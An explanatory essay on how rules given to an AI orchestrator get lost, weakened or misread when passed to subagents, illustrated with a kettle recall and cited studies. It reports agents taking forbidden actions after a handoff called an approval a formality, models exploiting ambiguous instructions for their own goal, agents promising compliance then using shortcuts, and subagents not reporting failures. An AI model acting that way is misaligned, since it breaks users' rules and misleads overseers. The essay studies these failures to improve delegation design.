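# What an AI agent must pass on when it delegates, so that subordinate agents read rules as intended

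## Why a rule can change meaning when a task is delegated

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads text, uses a tool such as a search engine or an email account, reads the result, and continues until the job is done. When a job is large, one agent, the orchestrator, often gives parts of it to other model instances, called subagents. The orchestrator's written instructions to a subagent are called the brief. Developers like this arrangement because subagents can work in parallel, each with its own tools, and the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything they read. But the subagents have to follow rules that the user gave to the orchestrator, often in the middle of a long conversation that the subagents did not see.

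What a model can take into account depends largely on its context window, the text available to it when it produces its next output. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window. Anthropic tells developers that the prompt string is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so the prompt must include any file path, error message or earlier decision that the subagent needs. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most subagents also load the project's standing instruction files, but two built-in research subagents skip them, so the prompt must restate any rule that those two need to follow. Unlike other subagents, a fork inherits the whole conversation so far.

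### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a company that makes electric kettles finds that some of them are faulty, and a user there asks an agent to prepare the recall. In one message of a long conversation, the user writes, "Don't contact customers until legal has signed off." This is a rule, meaning an instruction that limits how the agent may do the job, as distinct from what it should produce. The user may have explained the rule in another message, or in an email pasted in at the start.

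Before anyone can send a recall notice, someone has to clean the contact list and confirm which batches the company sold. The orchestrator gives this work to a subagent and writes a brief of a few lines. The software around the models starts a new instance and puts the brief into its context window, along with some general instructions and a list of tools (the customer database, an email account and a phone line). A handoff is this transfer of work, together with any text, files and permissions that go with it. After reading the brief, the subagent opens the contact list and finds that many of the addresses look old. One obvious way to check whether an address still works is to send something to it.

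Whether the subagent should do that depends on a sentence the user wrote to a different agent. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal AI agents in which the only link between the two agents is "fundamentally a prompt". One agent puts the task into ordinary language, and the other interprets it using its own persona and context. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, treats the gap between the two contexts as an information boundary, and found that information was also lost on the way back to the orchestrator. A subagent would fail to retrieve a web page and not report the failure, so the orchestrator would send it back to the same obstacle. The boundary also separates the subagent, which meets the doubtful case, from the orchestrator, which knows why the user made the rule.

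### Three ways a rule goes wrong

The rule may be missing from the brief. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured what is kept when a model summarises a conversation for the next agent. The summaries kept the facts almost intact but tended to lose the short phrases that limited their use, such as "for the scheduler only". On a scale where 1 means that every limiting phrase is kept word for word, summaries by GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B scored about 0.80 without a length limit and about 0.57 with a limit of 25 words. Instructions can also be lost when there is no length limit. In one task in *Harness as a Language* (2026), the user's prompt explicitly told the agent to search for lecture content before answering quiz questions, because the quiz tested fictional knowledge. Each agent had to copy the prompt to its subagent itself. The instruction was lost in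 the process, and the system with subagents did not search in any of its runs.

A subtler version of the same failure occurs when a subagent receives a rule but not the fact that triggers it. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents a bank's policy manual and customer cases. In some cases, a key fact had to pass through two handoffs to reach the agent with the duty to act. Of the facts that the agents discovered in those cases, Qwen2.5-32B lost none when it worked alone and 85% (22 of 26) when it worked as an orchestrator with subagents. As an orchestrator, gpt-4.1-mini lost 6% (1 of 18), so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. The experiment measured lost facts and did not test how models read rules. Still, the kettle subagent could fail in the same way if its brief included the rule about legal but not the fact that legal had yet to reply.

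In the second kind of failure, the rule is present but has lost its power to stop an action. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the kettle case. A reviewer finds that nobody has approved sharing a vendor summary, so sharing it is forbidden. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary anyway. Across six model configurations, handoffs that deferred responsibility for such a condition led to the forbidden action in 60.8% of episodes. When the handoff passed on the condition unchanged, no forbidden action followed. The receiving agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as non-blocking, so the 60.8% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The result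 does show that a word like "formality" can strongly affect what the next agent does when it cannot check the original record.

The remaining failure is the hardest to spot. The subagent has the rule word for word and treats it as binding, but reads it differently from the user, so it sends a message the user would have forbidden or refuses to send one the user would have allowed. Comparing the brief with the conversation will not reveal the problem, because the rule is worded the same in both. Signing the rule cryptographically will not reveal it either, because a signature protects a wrong reading as well as a right one. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator turned each of a user's requirements into a quotation plus a condition that code could check, and code then signed the result so that nobody could alter it in transit. With Qwen3-8B, this cut violations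 under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. The remaining violations arose before signing, when the model worked out what the requirements were, and they disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list. The tasks were synthetic, with numerical settings and exact answers, so the model only had to extract requirements that were already clear.

Evidence that subagents misread briefs goes back to the early systems, though it mostly concerns tasks and not rules. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, on a system that ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, reports that instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage" sent one subagent to the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines an agent that splits up the job of cloning the game Flappy Bird and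 gets back a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. Copying the original request into the brief would not be enough, Yan argues, because any number of details from the earlier conversation can affect how one should interpret the task. Those models are now old and newer ones write better briefs. The argument does not depend on the model, however: a detail that would settle the reading is no help to a subagent that never receives it, however capable it is. (How current models read a rule in that position is a matter for experiment, and the next section takes it up.)

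### Three borderline cases in the kettle recall

Suppose the kettle subagent's brief contains the user's sentence in full, and the subagent would never knowingly break the rule. A mass email telling owners to stop using their kettles clearly has to wait, whatever the reason for the rule. The difficult cases are those the rule's wording does not clearly settle, and an agent with this job could run into three of them within the hour.

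It could send a test email that doesn't mention the fault to the old addresses to see which ones bounce. It could phone a retailer to ask how many kettles from the faulty batches were sold in store. It could also answer a customer's question it finds in the mailbox about a toaster that has not arrived.

Two words in the rule are ambiguous. "Contact" may cover any message, or it may be short for "contact about the recall", which is how people talk when a recall is the topic. "Customers" may mean only the people who own the kettles, or it may include the shops the manufacturer sells to, since its sales department may well call those customers too. Knowing the user's reason for the rule would help, but the sentence fits two plausible reasons equally well. The company may have to tell the safety regulator about the fault before anyone else hears of it, or legal may be checking who on the contact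 list consented to receive messages.

| What the subagent might do | By the rule's words alone | If the regulator must hear of the fault first | If legal is checking who consented to messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a test email that does not mention the fault | Forbidden, if any message is "contact" | Acceptable: the email reveals nothing | Not acceptable: the recipient may never have agreed to messages |
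| Phone a retailer about the faulty batches | Unclear: a retailer may or may not be a "customer" | Not acceptable: the retailer learns of the fault before the regulator does | Acceptable: the consent check concerns people on the contact list |
| Answer a customer's question about an unrelated order | Forbidden, if any message is "contact" | Acceptable: the answer has nothing to do with the fault | Acceptable: the customer wrote first and wants a reply |

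Changing the reason for the rule reverses the right decision on both the test email and the phone call, even though the rule's wording stays the same. A subagent that reads the rule literally, taking "contact" to mean any message and "customers" to mean kettle owners, will hold back the test email, phone the retailer and leave the toaster question unanswered. If the reason is the regulator, all three decisions are wrong. If the reason is consent, the subagent gets the email and the call right, but only by luck.

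Extreme caution does not solve this. A subagent that avoids all three actions breaks no rule under any reading, but it may fail to confirm which batches were sold, which was half its job. A customer would then go without an answer for no reason that the user would recognise.

### Intent, rationale and exemplar

An orchestrator can pass on several kinds of background along with a rule, and people tend to confuse them. The intent is the result the user wants from the whole task, which here is something like "get the faulty kettles out of people's kitchens quickly". The rationale is the reason a particular rule exists, for example that the regulator must hear first. An exemplar is a decided case that shows how the rule applies, such as "we asked about phoning shops last time, and the answer was no".

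The intent in this example fits both rationales equally well, so knowing only the intent doesn't help a subagent judge the test email. The subagent may even be worse off, since a wish for speed is a reason to phone. Knowing the rationale settles both the test email and the phone call. The right exemplar can settle them too. But if the user once approved a reply about a late toaster, that decision helps only with similar cases. It doesn't show which rationale applies, because the reply was acceptable under both.

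The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the general problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to guess which details matter, such as whether he must use the same hand and whether he may put the hat back on once he is inside. Stating the rule in words removes much of that doubt, but Hart thought that in borderline cases the words do little more than give a clear example and leave the reader to judge how far the new case resembles it.

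Even a user who writes a more detailed rule must leave some of it to interpretation, as the nineteenth-century jurist Francis Lieber argued in a passage that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints. In his example, a housekeeper gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things the servant must work out, including that the money is for the meat and is not a present, and that he should go to a butcher nearby. Had the housekeeper spelled out all eight, Lieber argued, each would have needed specifications of its own. The servant manages because he has lived in the house and knows what meat the household buys. A new subagent is more like a servant on his first day, so the brief has to include some of what the household would have taught him. How much to include is a practical question, and Lieber's argument shows only that the brief cannot include everything.

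### What "as intended" can mean

All this assumes that there is an intended reading for the subagent to find. In the kettle recall, the user was thinking of the recall notice and quite possibly never thought about test emails. If so, and if "intended" means what the user had in mind at the time, the rule has no intended reading for the test email.

Aristotle proposed a solution in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are general, and some cases will not fit them. In such a case, he would correct the law by asking what the lawgiver "would have said had he been present". On this view, the intended reading of the kettle rule is the answer the user would give if the subagent could ask. From here on, "intended reading" means the way the person who gave a rule would apply it to a given case.

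Another standard is the purpose a reasonable person would see in the rule, whoever wrote it. It comes from a debate between Hart and Lon Fuller over a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which Schauer (2008) reconstructs in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that the rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and a fringe of doubtful ones. Fuller asked about a working military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in everyday speech, but Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. The toaster question is similar, because the words seem to cover it but neither purpose does. Schauer points out that the purpose a reasonable reader would find in a law is very different from what its drafters had in mind.

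That difference matters in practice when a task is delegated. A subagent that has only the sentence can at best read it as a reasonable reader would. It might sensibly guess that a recall rule about legal sign-off is probably about regulators, when this user was worried about consent. The orchestrator has the conversation, so it often doesn't have to guess.

A full record of what the rule-maker said does not always settle how a rule applies, because rule-makers have what Hart called a "relative indeterminacy of aim". Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has decided against cars and buses, but not about a child's electric toy car, because they have not yet had to weigh quiet against the child's pleasure. When the case comes up, somebody will have to choose. The same can happen in the kettle recall if the regulator must hear first, its office is closed until Monday, and a retailer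 is about to sell two hundred of the faulty kettles over the weekend. The user wanted the regulator told first and also wanted the kettles off the market, but has never had to rank the two. Even a perfect copy of the conversation would not contain the answer, so a subagent that picks one is making the user's decision.

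## How models read an unclear rule when they lack its background

A subagent that meets a borderline case must either act or stop. The kettle subagent has a list of old email addresses to check and the user's instruction, "Don't contact customers until legal has signed off", but it doesn't have the reason for the rule. Whatever it uses in place of that reason will largely determine whether it sends the test email.

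A model may fill in the missing background from its training. It has learned from a vast amount of text how such instructions usually work, and later training has added habits such as caution with outgoing mail. A subagent might hold the test email simply because it has learned to be careful about writing to strangers. It may instead choose the reading that suits the nearest goal in the prompt. If the brief calls for a list of working addresses by noon, the subagent can finish on time only if "contact" means "contact about the recall", so that reading is convenient. Or the subagent can ask the orchestrator whether a test email counts, and wait. Experiments show models doing all three, in proportions that depend on the model and on what is missing.

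### Guessing what the prompt leaves out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Every prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its job, and each requirement appeared in some prompts but not others. Scripts and a model grader, which the researchers had checked against human judgments, counted how often the outputs met each requirement.

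Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini guessed an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases, where a guess meant satisfying it at least 98% of the time. They guessed format conventions, such as opening with a summary, in 70.7% of cases, but requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather, in only 22.9%. The kettle subagent lacks information of the conditional kind, since it needs to know whether the rule still applies when an email doesn't mention the fault. The percentages don't carry over directly, though, because the experiment tested missing requirements for a piece of writing, not unclear prohibitions on an agent's actions.

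The guesses were also unstable. How often a model met an unstated requirement depended on which other requirements were in the prompt. Once Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicting requirements, the standard deviation across prompts was 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. Model updates also changed the guesses. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3, large drops of this kind were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A company could therefore test its recall agent in spring, leave the brief unchanged, and find in autumn that its subagents had started reading "contact" differently. Stating every requirement has a drawback too, because GPT-4o's average accuracy fell to 85.0% when a prompt contained 19 of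 them at once.

A newer benchmark, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests actions. It has 48 practical jobs, such as setting the access permissions on a folder, each with seven versions of the prompt. One version stated everything. In the others, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each ran in four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The graders always applied the full set of constraints, including any the agent had not seen.

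| What was wrong with the prompt | Agent finished the job | Agent kept the constraints | Agent did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal was missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| A constraint was ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| A constraint was missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal mostly fail to finish, while agents with an unclear constraint finish about as often as before but break the constraint in roughly half of their runs. The test was deliberately difficult, since the researchers put forbidden tools within reach and sometimes described them as if they were fair to use. An agent also can't be blamed for breaking a rule it never saw. Still, the difference between the rows makes sense, because a missing goal stops the work and the agent has to notice it, but an agent can finish without noticing that a rule is unclear. The kettle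 subagent can send its test emails, collect the bounces and deliver a clean list without ever noticing that "contact" is ambiguous.

This also affects when agents ask questions. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question from an agent got a complete answer, the share of fully successful runs would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing. Where a constraint was ambiguous, compliance would rise only from 46.6% to 50.8%, because agents seldom asked about constraints. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found something similar in commands for managing servers. Agents asked more as the target of a command became less clear, but they asked less at the vaguest level of intent than at the level before it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases that depended on the meaning of verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. No model pointed out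 the ambiguity in any of the five, though in some the model happened to take the safe reading.

A model can also notice an ambiguity and still read it unfairly. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. The stronger models identified the ambiguity and read it in favour of their goal, and those that did so reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict. A sensible orchestrator wouldn't create such a conflict on purpose, but a narrow assignment can create a small version of it. If a subagent's whole job is "working addresses by noon", its goal can conflict with that of the user, who wants the addresses only as part of a lawful recall.

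### The rule's words and its purpose

Researchers studied how people weigh a rule's wording against its purpose before they studied how models do. In experiments that Brian Flanagan and colleagues published in 2023, participants judged whether someone had broken a rule. In one story, an apartment has a rule against shoes, meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, and a barefoot guest with filthy feet does the opposite. Participants gave weight to both wording and purpose, but the wording counted for more when they had to wait 15 seconds before answering than when they had to answer within four.

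In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, extended in 2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan gave such cases to 13 models. To rule out that the models had memorised the published stories, they wrote new ones after the first four models' training data ended. They compared those four models' answers with those of 115 people, each of whom judged either the old stories or the new ones. Both wording and purpose influenced every model, on the new stories as well as the old. The average ratings of four newer small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) closely tracked the human averages, with a median correlation of 0.91. For these models, the wording counted about twice as much as the purpose.

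A high correlation can hide large differences in cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one of the experiments, Claude 3 Opus judged that a person had broken the rule in 89% to 98% of cases where they violated only its wording, and in 18% to 24% of cases where they violated only its purpose. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 54% to 70% and 46% to 49%. These are ranges because the prompt told the models either to hurry or to reflect. Those models are old, but the example is still useful. Suppose the kettle rule exists because the regulator must hear of the fault first. Then the test email violates only the rule's wording, like the new shoes, and the phone call to the retailer violates only its purpose, like the dirty feet, at least if a retailer is not a "customer". A subagent that judged as Claude 3 Opus did would tend to hold back the harmless email and make the harmful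 call.

The kettle subagent has less information than any reader in these experiments, because each story included the rule's purpose. The results show that models use a purpose when they have one, which is good news for anyone writing a brief, but not what purpose a model would assume if it had only the sentence. The models were also judging someone else's conduct, with no task of their own to finish.

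*Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT with human readers on an appeal case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier put to real judges and to students. Asked to explain its decision in a paragraph, GPT mentioned precedent 99% of the time and policy, the nearest legal equivalent of purpose, 0% of the time. The judges mentioned precedent in 61% of their explanations and policy in 16%, and the students mentioned each in 63%. These counts are weak evidence that the model is a strict literalist, because an explanation can leave out what influenced the decision. *Judge AI* notes that sympathy for a party seems to affect human judges who never mention it. The same caution should apply to a subagent's account of why it sent an email.

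### Different readers of the same text

The best test of whether a longer, more careful text makes readers agree uses the Model Spec, OpenAI's long public document on how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete document and had each judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it.

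Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. The judges flagged about 40% of responses on average, and two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, the usual correction for chance, was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and attributed most of them to interpretation rather than oversight. One user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans and received a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted the response because it revealed no bank's secrets. o3 judged that it broke the rule on regulated advice because it didn't state that the assistant was not a financial professional. In another case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and o3 approved the response while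 Claude objected. So treating one model as strict and another as lenient would not correct for the differences.

The requests were meant to be hard, so everyday ones would produce less disagreement. But the judges had a detailed document with worked examples, while the kettle subagent has only a single sentence. The finding matters most where a company pairs an expensive orchestrator with cheaper subagents from another developer. The orchestrator writes the rule with one reading in mind, the subagent applies another, and the orchestrator then reviews the work against its own reading.

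### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A subagent may also read a rule correctly and still not follow it. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 160 tasks built around arbitrary rules, such as starting a message with a lowercase letter and writing the rest in capitals. 110 of the tasks take place on a computer and 50 use a simulated robot. Each task has three alternative rules for the same goal, so an agent that follows its habits can satisfy at most one of them.

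In some tasks, agents watched a video of someone applying the rule. Before the agent acted, a separate copy of it answered a multiple-choice question about what the rule was. GPT-6 Astra, a strong model of late 2026, answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. For robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the matching runs.

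Much of that gap probably has little to do with rules. Picking the right rule from a list is easier than working it out, and a run counted as a success only if the agent also completed everything else, sometimes across several applications. When given written rules, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 88.9% of the easy computer tasks but 51.4% of the hard ones, which suggests that long workflows caused many of the failures. None of the rules was ambiguous, so *ICLWorld* measures something close to interpretation rather than interpretation itself. Habit still seems to have affected the results. When labelling the difficulty of programming problems, agents followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID number was odd or even.

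Following a rule in poker poses little practical difficulty, since the agent only has to name a move. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in, the rule it was following and its decision. In one hand it put its chance at 42% and the price at 16.7%, restated a rule that called for a raise whenever the gap exceeded five points, and then only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About a third of the errors that Wang could trace (218 of 653) were of this kind, and all but one of the 218 erred on the side of caution. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Among DeepSeek-Reasoner's traceable errors, only 8% were of this kind.

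A kettle subagent with the same tendency could write that the rule covers only recall messages and still leave the toaster question unanswered, to be safe. Having a subagent repeat the rule back confirms that it received the rule, but is poor evidence of what it will do. A promise to comply may be no better as evidence. In tests reported in *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times to open files one by one, then used a shortcut every time.

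Whether an agent follows a rule seems to depend partly on the kind of rule. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a GPT-4o agent that had guided 185 people through reflections on their careers. They coded all 17,930 conversation turns and compared them with the agent's instructions, which had changed between two rounds of the study.

The agent did fairly well on rules that anyone could check by counting. In the second round, 72% of its replies kept to a limit of two sentences, and it used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. It did badly on rules about manner. It was told to ask gently challenging questions but challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns, compared with 1.1% in the first round, which had no such instruction. It was also told not to validate everything automatically, yet it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of turns. That rate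 stayed between 48% and 57% whether people were exploring an idea, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and rose only when they committed to something. This looks much like automatic praise, although the agent arguably kept to the letter of the rule, since it didn't validate everything.

The model also broke some countable rules. The first set of instructions limited it to one question at a time, but about 40% of its turns asked for two or more answers. The instructions also required at least 15 responses from each person per session, which only 7% of sessions reached. The audit covers one old model in one job, and the two human coders agreed only weakly on what counted as a challenge, although they agreed that challenges were rare. Nepal and colleagues suggest that the split may persist in models after GPT-4o, because training and benchmarks both reward what a program can score. In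 the recall example, someone can check the rule "no email before legal's approval appears in the file" against a log. If the user had also wanted the subagent to be discreet with retailers, nobody could tell from a log whether it had been, and the subagent would have to decide what discretion means.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Several of these studies measure how much readers differ, and others measure how often they are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the first. Suppose a company runs the same kettle brief many times, and a share *p* of the subagents send the test email. Two subagents picked at random will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is one half when the group splits evenly and zero when all of them do the same thing. The error rate also depends on what the user meant. It is *p* if the user would have forbidden the email, and 1 − *p* if the user would have wanted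 it sent. So if no subagent sends the email, disagreement is zero, but the error rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Disagreement is therefore a sure sign that at least one model has misread the rule, and one can detect it without knowing the right answer. Agreement is some evidence that the models have read the rule correctly, but it is much weaker. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all five OpenAI models broke the specification together in 0.7% of the cases where their responses were most alike, against 9.7% where they differed most. But in one case with little disagreement, all five models, which had the same training, refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers judged that this refusal broke the specification, which tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and includes a similar example about tobacco.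 In *AM-Bench*, when a constraint was missing, all 20 combinations of model and harness had a success rate of zero.

Running the same subagent several times and taking a vote helps less than polling several people would, because it is more like asking one person repeatedly. Nunes and colleagues tuned each model's randomness setting to make its answers vary as much as people's do, but the answers still varied less. For a given story, the standard deviation of human ratings averaged 1.16 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o.

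More capable models often guess better when the right answer is the usual one. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But success on clear tasks doesn't reliably predict success on unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models in *AM-Bench* had the highest success rates of the five models when prompts stated everything, but the lowest, on average, when something was ambiguous or missing. Models may also fail to work out what a person wants from what the person is doing. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models a person's plan in simple planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, along with some of the person's goals, and asked for the full list of goals. At best, models gave a complete and correct list in 52% of cases.

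Even perfect reasoning would not solve the whole problem. Suppose, for illustration, that out of ten companies with a rule like the kettle rule, seven have it because of the regulator and three because of consent. A subagent that is given only the rule does best to assume the reason is the regulator and send the test email. For the three companies concerned about consent, every copy of the subagent will make the wrong decision every time, and a better model will only make that decision more reliably.

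## Choosing between a short brief and the full history

At the three companies worried about consent, the user may well have told the orchestrator the reason. If so, the subagent guesses wrong only because it never saw that part of the conversation. The obvious remedy is to pass on the whole conversation. Some agent software does this by default, while other software passes on only what the orchestrator writes. Developers have argued about this choice since 2025, but they have mostly considered research and programming, and seldom rules.

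### What crosses in each design

Claude Code usually gives a subagent a fresh context and a written brief, which uses fewer tokens than passing on the full history. The subagent also gets its own system prompt (the standing text that sets a model's role) and usually the project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A user can't bypass the brief by addressing the subagent by name, because the message still goes to the orchestrator, which writes the brief. The name only determines which subagent receives it.

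Another design transfers the whole conversation. In Docker Agent, a framework for building teams of agents, the next agent takes over within the same session and reads everything the user wrote, while the previous agent drops out. Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems* reserves the word "handoff" for this kind of transfer, and OpenAI uses it the same way.

A fork also inherits the whole conversation, but its parent stays in charge and receives only the fork's final result. In Claude Code, a fork also has its parent's system prompt, tools and model, so it is nearly the same agent working on a separate task. Forks and transfers can pass on only what the parent still has, so if the software has replaced the early part of a long conversation with a summary, the subagent inherits the summary.

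Shared files work differently because nobody has to send them. Besides the project instruction files, examples include the common file system that OpenAI's Agents API gives the main agent and subagents, and the single to-do list that Docker Agent can give a team. But a file contains only the rules someone has written in it, so the kettle rule, typed in the middle of a conversation, will be missing unless the user or the orchestrator adds it. A subagent may also never open a shared file unless its brief mentions it.

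The table below compares the defaults. The Hermes Agent row comes from Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*. Two rows come from OpenAI's *Handoffs*, on its software kit for building agents, and *Multi-agent*, on its API. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the official guide for its programming agent Codex, does not specify the default, so the Codex row relies on Vaughan's *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (2026) and a forum thread, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, from users who examined the source code.

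| System and design | Does the subagent see the user's own words? | System prompt | Project instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | No, only the brief | Its own | Yes |
| Claude Code, Explore and Plan subagents | No, only the brief | Their own | No, except those in subfolders where they work |
| Claude Code, fork | Yes | Its parent's | Yes, with the conversation |
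| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | Yes, unless the developer sets a filter | Its own | Not covered in the guide |
| OpenAI API, Multi-agent | The main agent decides how much to pass on | A standard text for subagents | Not covered in the guide |
| Codex, Multi-Agent V2 | Yes, but without the parent's reasoning and tool records | Text for its own role | Rules from AGENTS.md can reach it |
| Docker Agent, delegation | No, only a task and the expected output | Its own | Not covered in the guide |
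| Docker Agent, handoff | Yes | Its own | Not covered in the guide |
| Hermes Agent | No, only a goal and a context field | Built from the brief | Yes, except SOUL.md |

The Explore and Plan subagents skip the project files to save time and money. Anthropic's reason is that the orchestrator still has the files when it reads the results, so most rules don't need to reach the subagent. The orchestrator can still apply rules about the result, such as how to format it, but rules about actions need to reach the subagent before it acts, because the orchestrator can't recall an email that has already been sent. Explore searches code and can't edit files, so it can do little damage. But developers can also make their own subagents skip most of these files, and one of those might have access to an email account.

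A rule in a project file has an advantage over a rule in a brief, because it arrives word for word even if the orchestrator forgets it. But subagents may not inherit every file. Hermes leaves out SOUL.md, which describes the main agent's persona, so if a user writes "never email anyone without asking me" there, ordinary subagents don't receive the rule. A rule that does arrive may not be enforced. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control.

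These defaults also change between versions. Version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's kit collapsed the earlier conversation into one message, and version 0.7.0 made that optional, according to the release notes *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*. In the collapsed form, the user's words appear in a message labeled as the assistant's. Recent versions of Claude Code let the orchestrator start a fork on its own, so one delegation may pass on the whole conversation and the next only a few lines. A developer who updates the software can therefore change what subagents are told about a rule without editing any prompt.

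### Anthropic's case for briefs

Anthropic and Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published opposing advice a day apart in June 2025. Anthropic described its research system, where the agents read far more than they report. Subagents with separate contexts can follow different lines of inquiry at the same time and return only the important findings. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

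When subagents have separate contexts, the brief has to be good. Anthropic concluded that it needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The failed brief about the semiconductor shortage contained little beyond an objective. One more line, assigning 2021 to one subagent and different parts of the 2025 supply chain to the other two, would probably have prevented the mix-up.

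None of the four parts is a rule about conduct, though, or the reason for one. Task boundaries come closest, but they define which work belongs to a subagent, and it can break a rule while doing only that work. The kettle subagent could get a brief with all four parts done well, follow it, and still send the test email. Its objective would be a list of working addresses, its format a spreadsheet, its tools the customer database and the email account, and its boundary the buyers of the faulty batches.

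Anthropic's figures compare groups of agents with single agents, not short briefs with full histories. On its internal research test, Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The group found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, failed. Single agents used about four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process and developers pay for) as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Dividing the work therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as giving it to one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

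The evidence supports giving agents separate contexts as a way to get more reading done. Anthropic thought separate contexts were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context, and gave most programming as an example of work with little to run in parallel. If a rule depends on the rest of the conversation, agents need shared context even when the task is simple.

### Cognition's case for full traces

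Yan, writing for Cognition, argues that subagents should receive full traces, the complete record of an agent's messages and actions. For the Flappy Bird job, that record includes the user's request and whatever the orchestrator learned from its own tool calls before dividing up the work.

Yan then argued that full traces aren't enough either. Two subagents with the same history can still produce a bird and a background that don't match, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan wrote that "actions carry implicit decisions", and agents working in parallel make those decisions separately. In 2025, Yan advised using a single agent that works through the job in order and, for very long jobs, having another model compress the history.

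The argument applies to rules at least as well as to visual styles. Suppose the kettle user never explained the rule, and the orchestrator starts two forks. One takes "contact" to mean contact about the recall, so it checks old addresses and sends test emails. The other takes it to mean any message, so it sorts the mailbox and leaves the toaster question unanswered. At least one of them has misread the user, even though both read everything the user wrote. The company has also applied two versions of its rule to its customers.

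Yan's essay gives examples but no measurements, so it can't show how often this happens. The two companies' practices in mid-2025 were also closer than their advice suggests. Yan noted with approval that Claude Code usually gave subagents questions to answer rather than code to write, and never ran the main agent in parallel with them.

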